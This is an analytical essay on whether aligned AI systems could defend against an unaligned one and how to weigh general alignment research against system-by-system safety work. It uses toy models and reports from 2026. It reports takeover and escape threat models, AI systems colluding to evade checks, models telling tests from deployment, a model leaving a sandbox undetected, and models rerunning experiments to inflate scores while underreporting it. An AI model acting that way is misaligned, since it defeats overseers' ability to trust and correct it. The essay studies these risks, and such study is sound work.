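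The argument requires safe systems to have a large lead over unsafe ones. Barak told readers he meant a lead like the United States' advantage over North Korea, not over Russia. He wants developers always to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety. He accepts that a hostile superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity.

### The replies to Barak

Several readers doubted that defenders could hold such a lead everywhere. One pointed out that defenders would have to cope with every dangerous technology, and that a 95% chance of coping with each of ten gives only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten. The same reader noted that a defence can be possible in principle but still out of reach. Nobody in 1825 could have deflected an asteroid, although doing so takes only a finite amount of knowledge and equipment.

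Much of the exchange was about biology. Barak thought that 5,000 experts preparing for an attack would have a good chance against 50 experts planning one. A reader replied that 5,000 might not be enough to keep deaths below 30% if the attackers used mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Lockdowns might not help, because the bacteria could also kill plants. A third participant doubted that anyone could build such bacteria. These numbers are guesses, and Barak said that he was no expert in biology. He agreed that an attack's inability to kill everyone is little comfort if it can still kill 90% of people.

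The most damaging reply is that the defenders could share the attacker's flaw. This could happen if a powerful AI copied itself onto most of the world's computers, which would resemble Hubinger's homogeneous takeoff. Barak's comparison with North Korea assumes that other countries don't share Kim's aims. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being unaligned. If they fail independently, on average nine aligned systems face one unaligned system. If all ten are copies, there is a 90% chance that all are aligned and a 10% chance that none are, leaving no aligned system to resist.

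Another reader expected the most powerful system at any time to be misaligned, because companies that are careful about alignment will be slower. Barak replied, much as Hubinger does, that companies have a commercial reason to invest in alignment. But two readers pointed out that a system that hid its aims would seem just as useful as an aligned one until it acted on them.

### Why the defenders might lose

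Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects good AI systems to fail in many scenarios even if they are powerful. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Suppose an aligned system reports that a rival company's AI is planning an attack and asks permission to disable the rival's data centre. The people in charge may be unable to tell whether the warning is honest or a bid for power. An AI that accepts human control has to wait for their decision, and the rival AI can attack in the meantime.

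Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees only extreme options, such as using force to prevent anyone from building such AI, or putting a friendly AI that people can't correct in charge of defence. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them successfully.

The law would also restrict defensive AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that people or companies will own the aligned systems and be liable for their actions, so these systems can't break into other people's servers. A hostile AI, however, can spread through hacked computers and hire helpers with stolen money. A defensive AI might have the legal status of a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service or even a sovereign power. Without the permission of the hostile AI's owner, perhaps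 only an official police AI could stop the hostile AI, and only if the hostile AI had broken a law. The police would have no grounds to intervene against an AI that gathered power legally until the last moment.

Legal status also brings advantages such as money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments can also give the defenders more powers, though an AI with emergency powers could endanger the public. Legal limits would still slow the defence, which matters most when there is little time.

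#### Does the defender need every weapon?

Van Merwijk's *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* claims that a defender needs broadly all its attacker's capabilities, and supports this with comparisons to human conflicts. Security services have to be able to track suspects and win a gunfight with terrorists. Someone who protects computers needs much the same knowledge as someone who breaks into them, because both must find the weak points. If the thesis is right, weak AI can't be used to protect the world from strong AI.

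He admits that he has not argued the thesis thoroughly and that it may be too strong. As an exception, he says a defender may be able to rule out a whole class of weaknesses without finding any of them. In formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software has no flaws of a certain kind, which takes different skills from hacking.

The exception matters because some defences, such as the ventilation and protective equipment that Hobbhahn favours against epidemics, don't have to match the attacker's abilities. But a system that has to hunt down a hostile AI on the internet probably needs its opponent's skills.

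#### The balance in each domain

The multipolar analysis estimates the balance between attack and defence in six domains. It calls the estimates speculative.

| Domain | Present balance | How defensive AI might help | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Faster detection; vaccines that spread by themselves | Whether detection can keep up; whether the public would accept such vaccines |
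| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Formal verification; automatic repairs | Whether defenders adopt the tools quickly |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Tools that check claims | Whether the truth prevails |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Personal advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, rapid response, laser defences | New weapons; slow purchasing |
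| Economic power | Uncertain | Taking up business niches before a hostile AI can | Illegal markets; collusion between AI systems |

Defence has no clear advantage in any row. According to the analysis's "single domain theorem", losing one domain could break the whole defence, but this applies only if winning that domain is enough for a takeover. Releasing a sufficiently deadly germ might be enough, while winning an argument with one official would not be. Barak's ratio of total resources can therefore be misleading, since a large surplus in computer security does nothing to stop an epidemic.

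### Yudkowsky's alternative

If aligned systems can't reliably beat an unaligned one, people might try to ensure that nobody builds it. In a list of reasons for pessimism published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first group with a powerful aligned AI must use it for a "pivotal" task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which developers train neural networks. He uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the task would take, and does not recommend it.

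Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five other groups will be able to as well. He argues that a safe but weak system could not stop a careless company from building a dangerous one. Any system strong enough to stop all the other groups could also kill everyone, so its alignment would have to work the first time it operated at that level.

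He applies the same reasoning to interpretability. Suppose one company looks inside its AI, sees that it is planning to kill people, and refuses to run it. Another company may still run a similar AI two years later, and the discovery doesn't tell the first company how to build a strong system without such plans. On this view, general understanding has to lead to a system that someone can use to protect the world.

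Yudkowsky also rejects the idea of using AI systems to keep one another in check. He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and exclude humanity. An AI that checks another AI's designs might approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. This is a strong objection to relying on a balance of power among unaligned systems. It is weaker against Barak's argument, because his defenders are supposed to be aligned and would have no reason to accept the bargain. But if developers were wrong to believe the defenders were aligned, the defenders could join the systems they were meant to stop.

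A pivotal act is dangerous even if the AI works as intended, because a government that learned of a plan to disable its computers might attack first. One reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thinks an act that only prevents any other AI from taking control for the foreseeable future might be much easier than one that takes control of the world forever. The essay itself predicts that if nobody acts, there will be a standoff in which many groups have AI that can improve itself and the first to attack probably wins.

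A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* thinks it "much more robust" to ensure that someone builds a good AI product than to prevent anyone from building a bad one. This strategy is robust in that it doesn't need every rival to cooperate. But customers can only drive a bad product off the market if it depends on them, and a hostile AI running on stolen computers would not.

### Nine systems against one

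A simple example shows how the disagreements fit together. Suppose ten AI systems have equal ability and equal computing power, and exactly one is unaligned. It needs 90 days to prepare an attack. A countermeasure takes three times as much work, or 270 days for one system, so the nine aligned systems can design it together in 30 days. People then need another 30 days to manufacture and install it. If m systems' worth of computing power goes into the defence, the total time in days is

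270/m + 30

With all nine at work, the defence takes 60 days to prepare. If it isn't ready in time, the attack destroys some of the defenders' computers or kills people. Assume that the defenders then use all their remaining computers to fight back, and that they can still win if they have at least three times the attacker's computing power.

| Defenders' effort and warning | Defence ready | Attack destroys 10% of their computers | Attack destroys 70% of their computers | Attack kills most people |
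|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine systems, 60 days' warning | In time | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| All nine systems, 30 days' warning | 30 days late | Defenders win, 8.1 to 1 | Defenders lose, 2.7 to 1 | Catastrophe |
| A third of their computing power, 90 days' warning | 30 days late | Defenders win, 8.1 to 1 | Defenders lose, 2.7 to 1 | Catastrophe |
| Ten times the computing power, 30 days' warning | 3 days late | Defenders win, 81 to 1 | Defenders win, 27 to 1 | Catastrophe |

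The result depends on how much damage a first strike can do. If the damage is small, the defenders win in every row, even when they are a month late. If the strike would kill most people, only a defence that is ready in time can help, and even ten times the computing power doesn't make up for 30 days of lost warning. Resources decide the outcome mainly between these extremes, when the strike does great damage but both sides can keep fighting.

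Barak and his critics can therefore agree about the ratio of resources and still expect different outcomes. His example of North Korea belongs in the small-strike column because other countries can retaliate, while the fear of engineered germs belongs in the last column. His argument depends more on his belief that killing everyone is extremely hard than on the number of aligned systems.

The table assumes that the unaligned system doesn't grow. Suppose it secretly doubles its power every month, while the defenders, who need permission for each expansion, double theirs every two months. The defenders' nine-to-one lead falls to three to one after about three months and disappears after a little over six. Late detection would then leave them with less time and a smaller advantage.

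There is some reason to expect an earlier and weaker attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI that expects its developers to replace it may gamble on a takeover that will probably fail. It may also overestimate its chances or have a more modest goal than taking over the world. Developers now replace their models every few weeks or months, so an unaligned system might soon face replacement. A failed attempt would alert everyone before a stronger system tried, provided that people survived it and recognised it as an attack.

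### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

No one has yet seen aligned AI systems fight an unaligned one, but attackers have already used AI against ordinary defences. Martin (2026) reported on November 24, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals use to test networks. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

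These tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but gave a typical attacker no new abilities. They exploited familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. The NCSC said good security practice would stop nearly everything it had seen.

This supports Barak's view that better attackers do not automatically bring disaster. AI has also helped defenders. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. An article from RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that earlier automated hacking tools became standard equipment for both attackers and defenders, and expects the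 same to happen with AI after a period in which some organisations are exposed.

Defenders still have a serious weakness, because good practice stops attacks only where people follow it. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and attackers could exploit them by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Dave Chismon of the NCSC described another weakness in September, when he said that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Chismon expected attacks to grow as a result.

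Britain's plan for a "Cyber Shield" shows what an organised defence by AI might involve. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, AI agents would find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* adds that each organisation would control the agents on its own network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects "significant delivery challenges". The shield will take time to build because so many organisations need to cooperate.

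#### Why stronger systems may be different

The reassuring part of the NCSC's finding depends on attackers using old weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week later the AI Security Institute announced that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaws. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk. If models can find new flaws themselves, advice about known flaws will protect people less well.

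Future attacks may also be harder to detect. The NCSC warned that developers of hacking tools could start to prioritise stealth, and AISI found in tests of Mythos 5.2 that a model could sometimes leave a sandbox without raising an alarm. In the example of the ten systems, a stealthy attacker would leave less warning time, possibly none.

The motives could change as well. The NCSC says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. That is reasonable for criminals and governments, who need a working economy and have something to lose from retaliation. An unaligned AI might have neither concern, so the restraint of human attackers is weak evidence of how it would behave.

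Finally, victims of cyberattacks can usually recover, for example by restoring files from a backup, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent. An expert interviewed by Computer Weekly says cyberspace has so far been a place of harm but not catastrophe, partly because people can normally use advanced code for protection as well as attack, but thinks AI puts this balance in doubt. The autumn's attacks are therefore reasonable evidence about frequent, limited attacks by people, but very weak evidence about an irreversible first strike.

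### What each route adds to the defence

Making each system safe would supply the nine aligned systems in the example, along with the evidence people should demand before giving them access to power grids and laboratories. It can also provide the earliest warning, because a company that monitors its own AI may discover a plan before the AI escapes. That helps only if the company with the unaligned system monitors it properly, and such a company is less likely to do so than one chosen at random.

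General understanding of AI would help people judge whether they have nine defenders against one unsafe system or ten systems with the same hidden flaw. It could also make it easier to design AI systems with different weaknesses. For example, a developer might train the defenders by a different method from the attacker, so that they would be less likely to become misaligned for the same reason.

It might also reduce the distrust that Byrnes describes. If people could verify that a defensive AI was reporting honestly, they could approve its requests sooner. In the example, cutting the 30 days for manufacture and installation to 10 would reduce the warning needed to 40 days, while doubling the defenders' computing power would reduce it only to 45. Some of the delay would remain even with full trust, because factories need time, but better evidence about the defenders could help more than additional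 defenders.

However, neither route supplies everything the defence needs. People would also have to filter air, make vaccines and install the software repairs that an aligned AI writes. The best protection against a devastating first strike may be equipment that is already in place, because it does not depend on a warning. Both routes could give people trustworthy AI to help design that equipment, but governments and companies would still have to pay for it before they knew which attack to expect.

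## When each route is the better investment

Governments and companies have limited money and few experts, so more work on one kind of protection usually means less on another. Whether general understanding or system-by-system safety is the better investment depends on how many systems could cause a catastrophe, how far findings transfer between systems, how many developers adopt those findings, how much time is left and how hard alignment is.

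### A toy model with 20 developers

Suppose 20 developers each build one powerful AI system, and each system independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Nobody knows the real figures, so this example only illustrates what the choice depends on.

A funder can pay for one of two projects. A system-by-system project would make one developer's system perfectly safe. A general project would look for a finding that halves the risk from any system whose developer applies it. A successful system-by-system project would lower the total risk only from 64% to 62%, because the other 19 systems would be as dangerous as before. A successful general project would lower it to 40% if all 20 developers apply the finding and to 54% if ten do, but would leave it at 64% if none do.

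The ranking reverses if only one developer can build a dangerous system. The total risk is then 5%. Making that system perfectly safe leaves no risk, while the general finding leaves 2.5%.

So far we have assumed that both projects succeed, but general research is usually less certain to. The last column of the table shows the chance of success the general project needs to reduce the risk as much, on average, as a system-by-system project that is certain to succeed.

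| Developers who apply the finding | Total risk if the general project succeeds | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 54% | 18% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 99% |
| 0 | 64% | Can't match it |

A rough rule covers other cases. The general project is better if

q × a × N × r > s

N is the number of dangerous systems, a is adoption, r is the share of a system's risk that the finding removes, q is the chance that the finding arrives in time, and s is the share of one system's risk that the system-by-system project removes. With 20 systems, full adoption and a finding that halves the risk, the left side is 10q, so q must be above 10%. The exact figure in the table is 8%, because preventing one catastrophe is worth more when the other systems are also less likely to cause one.

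The result depends mostly on the number of dangerous systems and on adoption. It also assumes that work on one system helps only that system, which favours general understanding. In practice, developers copy each other. If nine others copied the system-by-system project and halved their own risk, the total would fall to 52%, slightly lower than with a general finding that ten developers apply. FAR.AI's comparison of defences against jailbreaks suggests that such copying is possible, because the best results came from steady work with known methods. In the model, the benefit of an improvement depends on how far it spreads, whichever route it came from.

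The comparison also depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 developers use the same training method, with a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every system catastrophic. The total risk is 5%, and making one system safe leaves it at 5%. A finding with a 50% chance of removing the flaw would cut the total to 2.5% if every developer applied it. If only 19 did, the total would still be 5%, because the last system would fail whenever the flaw existed. Shared flaws therefore make general knowledge more valuable only if every developer applies it.

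The number of dangerous systems also changes over time. When a dangerous ability first appears, only one company may have it, and that company should concentrate on its own model. If open-weight models catch up in two to six months, as they did in 2026, a funder planning five years ahead should expect many such systems.

### How much time is left

A finding is useful only if it arrives before the catastrophe. Suppose the general project takes three years and has a one in three chance of working, and the first system able to cause a catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. The project finishes in time in 70% of cases, so q is about 23%. In the toy model, it beats the system-by-system project if at least eight of the 20 developers apply the finding. With five years instead of ten, q falls to about 13% and at least 13 developers must apply it. An eight-year project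 with the same chance of working doesn't beat the system-by-system project even with ten years available and all 20 developers applying the finding.

In the toy model, however, a system only has to be made safe once. In practice, developers replace their models every few weeks or months, so the funder would have to pay for much of the system-by-system project again with each release. The funder would not have to pay again for a finding that carries over to new models. This favours general understanding if there is plenty of time.

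Forecasts of the time left are based on little evidence. For example, a simple eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026 predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. It appears in *Notes*, where METR publishes its rougher research updates.

In November, OpenAI published data on its models' pretraining loss that might point to an earlier date (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model assigns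 to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

AI that speeds up AI research could explain the change, but so could a backlog of results from ordinary human research arriving together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The difference matters to a funder because progress should slow again once a backlog runs out, whereas AI that improves AI research could sustain or increase the new pace.

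Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal through post-training. He adds that the sample of code was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation and thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. That seems reasonable, but the factor of seven describes one stage of one company's training, and this evidence alone does not show that the time left has shrunk in the same proportion.

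The same data also show the current limits of general understanding. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A funder therefore can't use the curve to tell when AI will be able to engineer a virus.

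#### Buying time

Developers could also try to slow down until safety research catches up. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, describes the plan, a developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in response and wants to work on shared measures, but he objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

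In the toy model, such limits would raise q without any new discovery, because more research would finish in time. They would help both routes, since a milestone could require a better theory or better monitors. But the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe may also be the least likely to follow the limits.

### Could AI do the research?

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, understanding might come much sooner. Richard Ngo is hopeful because he expects the big breakthroughs in alignment to be fairly simple. He thinks they will resemble new theories in physics, which make precise and powerful predictions, rather than a huge program that somebody has to check line by line. People could then recognise a good theory from an AI even if they could not have found it themselves.

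Boaz Barak doubts that any single insight will be enough to make AI safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that an AI much better at finding software flaws would not make anyone's computer safer unless companies already had a way to send out fixes and users' devices could check that the fixes were genuine. He expects AI safety to need similar infrastructure, built before the insights arrive. He also expects no pause between the first AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI, so by the time such a system exists, AI will already have many chances to do harm. The system will need to browse the web and use other people's software, and attackers can exploit both.

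A breakthrough could be easy to recognise, as Ngo thinks, and still not be enough, as Barak thinks. Ngo's hope is about q, the chance of finding something in time, while much of Barak's doubt is about a, the number of developers ready to use it. But a breakthrough may be harder to recognise than Ngo suggests, because Nate Soares argued that a theory would get its first real test only when an AI system could take power.

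#### A test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, tests whether AI can invent a new training method. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access to improve on a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

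Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the test's rules, the researchers credited it with 15%, apparently from copying older methods. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still could not fully reproduce its results, so the models had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

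The models' reports weaken Ngo's hope more than their scores do. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance, and their reasoning showed awareness that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully. In safety research, a developer might rely on a false success, which could make it more dangerous than a failure reported honestly.

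This test covered one task and two models, both of which already have successors. It also tested the invention of a method, whereas Ngo was writing about scientific theories. A precise theory might be easier to check than a training method whose benefit is hard to distinguish from luck.

#### Repairing failures that people can measure

AI has done much better at reducing known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, one at a time, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used safety benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

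The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers developed methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The researchers had at most eight hours, which is very short for a research project. Still, agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than those that started from scratch.

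Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, acknowledges that it is "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. Common failures are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues consider repairing them comparatively safe to hand over to AI, because a benchmark can test whether a repair works. In research that people find hard to judge, an AI's mistakes could go unnoticed.

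A benchmark can also mislead. In November, Uzay Girit and others reported in METR's *Notes* that they had used AI investigators to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. An agent that keeps any training that raises a safety score might therefore teach a model to behave well in tests. The check on an unused benchmark and a longer simulated audit make this less likely but don't rule it out, because they were tests too.

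The agents used trial and error to find training methods that transfer, and they did not explain why the methods work. This is useful for making systems safe but adds little to general understanding. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates three jobs that AI might take over: running experiments, working out what alignment means and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He expects AI to take over experiments most readily. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, though researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments. In Chen's study, people had already designed the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to do the work that Cotton-Barratt expects to be harder to automate.

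For the next few years, then, automation will probably help system-by-system safety more than general understanding. That could be a reason to give system-by-system work more computing power, which AI can use to repair systems. It could also be a reason for human researchers to move towards theory and test design, where AI can't yet replace them. These recommendations are compatible because computing power and researchers can be allocated separately.

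### How hard alignment is

Chris Olah drew a chart of opinions about how hard it will be to align superintelligent AI. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, and the points in between are, in increasing difficulty, building a steam engine, landing on the Moon and solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Evan Hubinger, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the problem is at the easy end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks they could still fail in that case, but he does not expect them to.

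Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replies that people can get even an easy problem wrong. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and inventors improved it over many years. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes because pumps had never needed any, and he is said to have driven into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle if any mistake would kill them. They would not have learned from working on pumps that it needed brakes.

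Dickens describes two ways to fail. In one, the methods that aligned the last model fail on the next, and a little tinkering would fix them, but the new model escapes first. In the other, a company knows how to align its AI but skips the work because it is afraid of losing a race. Even if alignment is easy and the methods for weaker AI carry over to superintelligence, Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10%, which he calls an off-the-cuff estimate.

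Different failures call for different investments. With more general understanding, Cugnot might have foreseen that a vehicle, unlike a pump, must be able to stop. Such understanding wouldn't help if a company already knew what to do and refused to do it. If alignment is as easy as in Hubinger's hopeful case, more research of either kind may matter less than getting every developer to spend a few extra months on known methods.

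If alignment is about as hard as the Moon landing, the case for general understanding is stronger. Apollo's engineers tested each part thoroughly, but they also used a theory of motion to predict where a spacecraft would go before they launched it. AI developers can test their systems, but they have no comparable theory.

If alignment is extremely hard, both routes will probably fail. Suppose a system-by-system project removes only 5% of one system's risk, and a general project has a 2% chance of finding something that halves every system's risk. In the toy model with full adoption, the general project still reduces the total risk about five times as much, but only by half a percentage point on average, from about 64%. If ten of the 20 developers agreed not to build their systems, the total would fall to 40%. Someone who thinks alignment is this hard therefore has more reason to work for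 limits on AI development than to do either kind of research.

### Doing both

In the toy model, the funder must choose one kind of work, but each kind can make the other more useful. Suppose all 20 developers test their systems and catch half of those that would cause a catastrophe. The total risk falls from 64% to 40%. If a general finding then improves the tests so that they catch three quarters, the risk falls to 22%. The finding would not reduce the risk if nobody ran the tests.

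Checks on individual systems can also test a theory. Researchers still can't say in advance which models are most vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Before the next eight models come out, a team with a theory could write down whether it expects each to be more or less vulnerable than the typical model so far. If both outcomes were equally likely, a team that guessed would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts. The tests would give developers information about each model and help everyone judge whether to trust the theory on the ninth. For the trial to be fair, the developers would have to publish the failures as well as the successes.

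Theorists can also find research topics in the argument that a particular safeguard works. In September, METR's researchers set out the claims that would have to be true for one of their monitors to work, with the evidence for each and the gaps that remained. The monitor checks an AI agent's actions one by one and can block them. A gap that appears in the arguments for many monitors would be a good subject for general research, because closing it would help all of them.

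*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, similarly divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It notes that some assessment tools also help with the other two. It also identifies areas where it is in rivals' own interest to share what they know, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash would harm both.

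Sharing of this kind could raise adoption, which matters a lot in the toy model. It works best for knowledge that gives competitors little commercial advantage. A company might readily share a test for deception but keep secret a discovery about how networks learn, because the discovery could help a rival train a stronger model. The most general findings may therefore spread most slowly between companies, unless universities or governments pay for the research and publish it.
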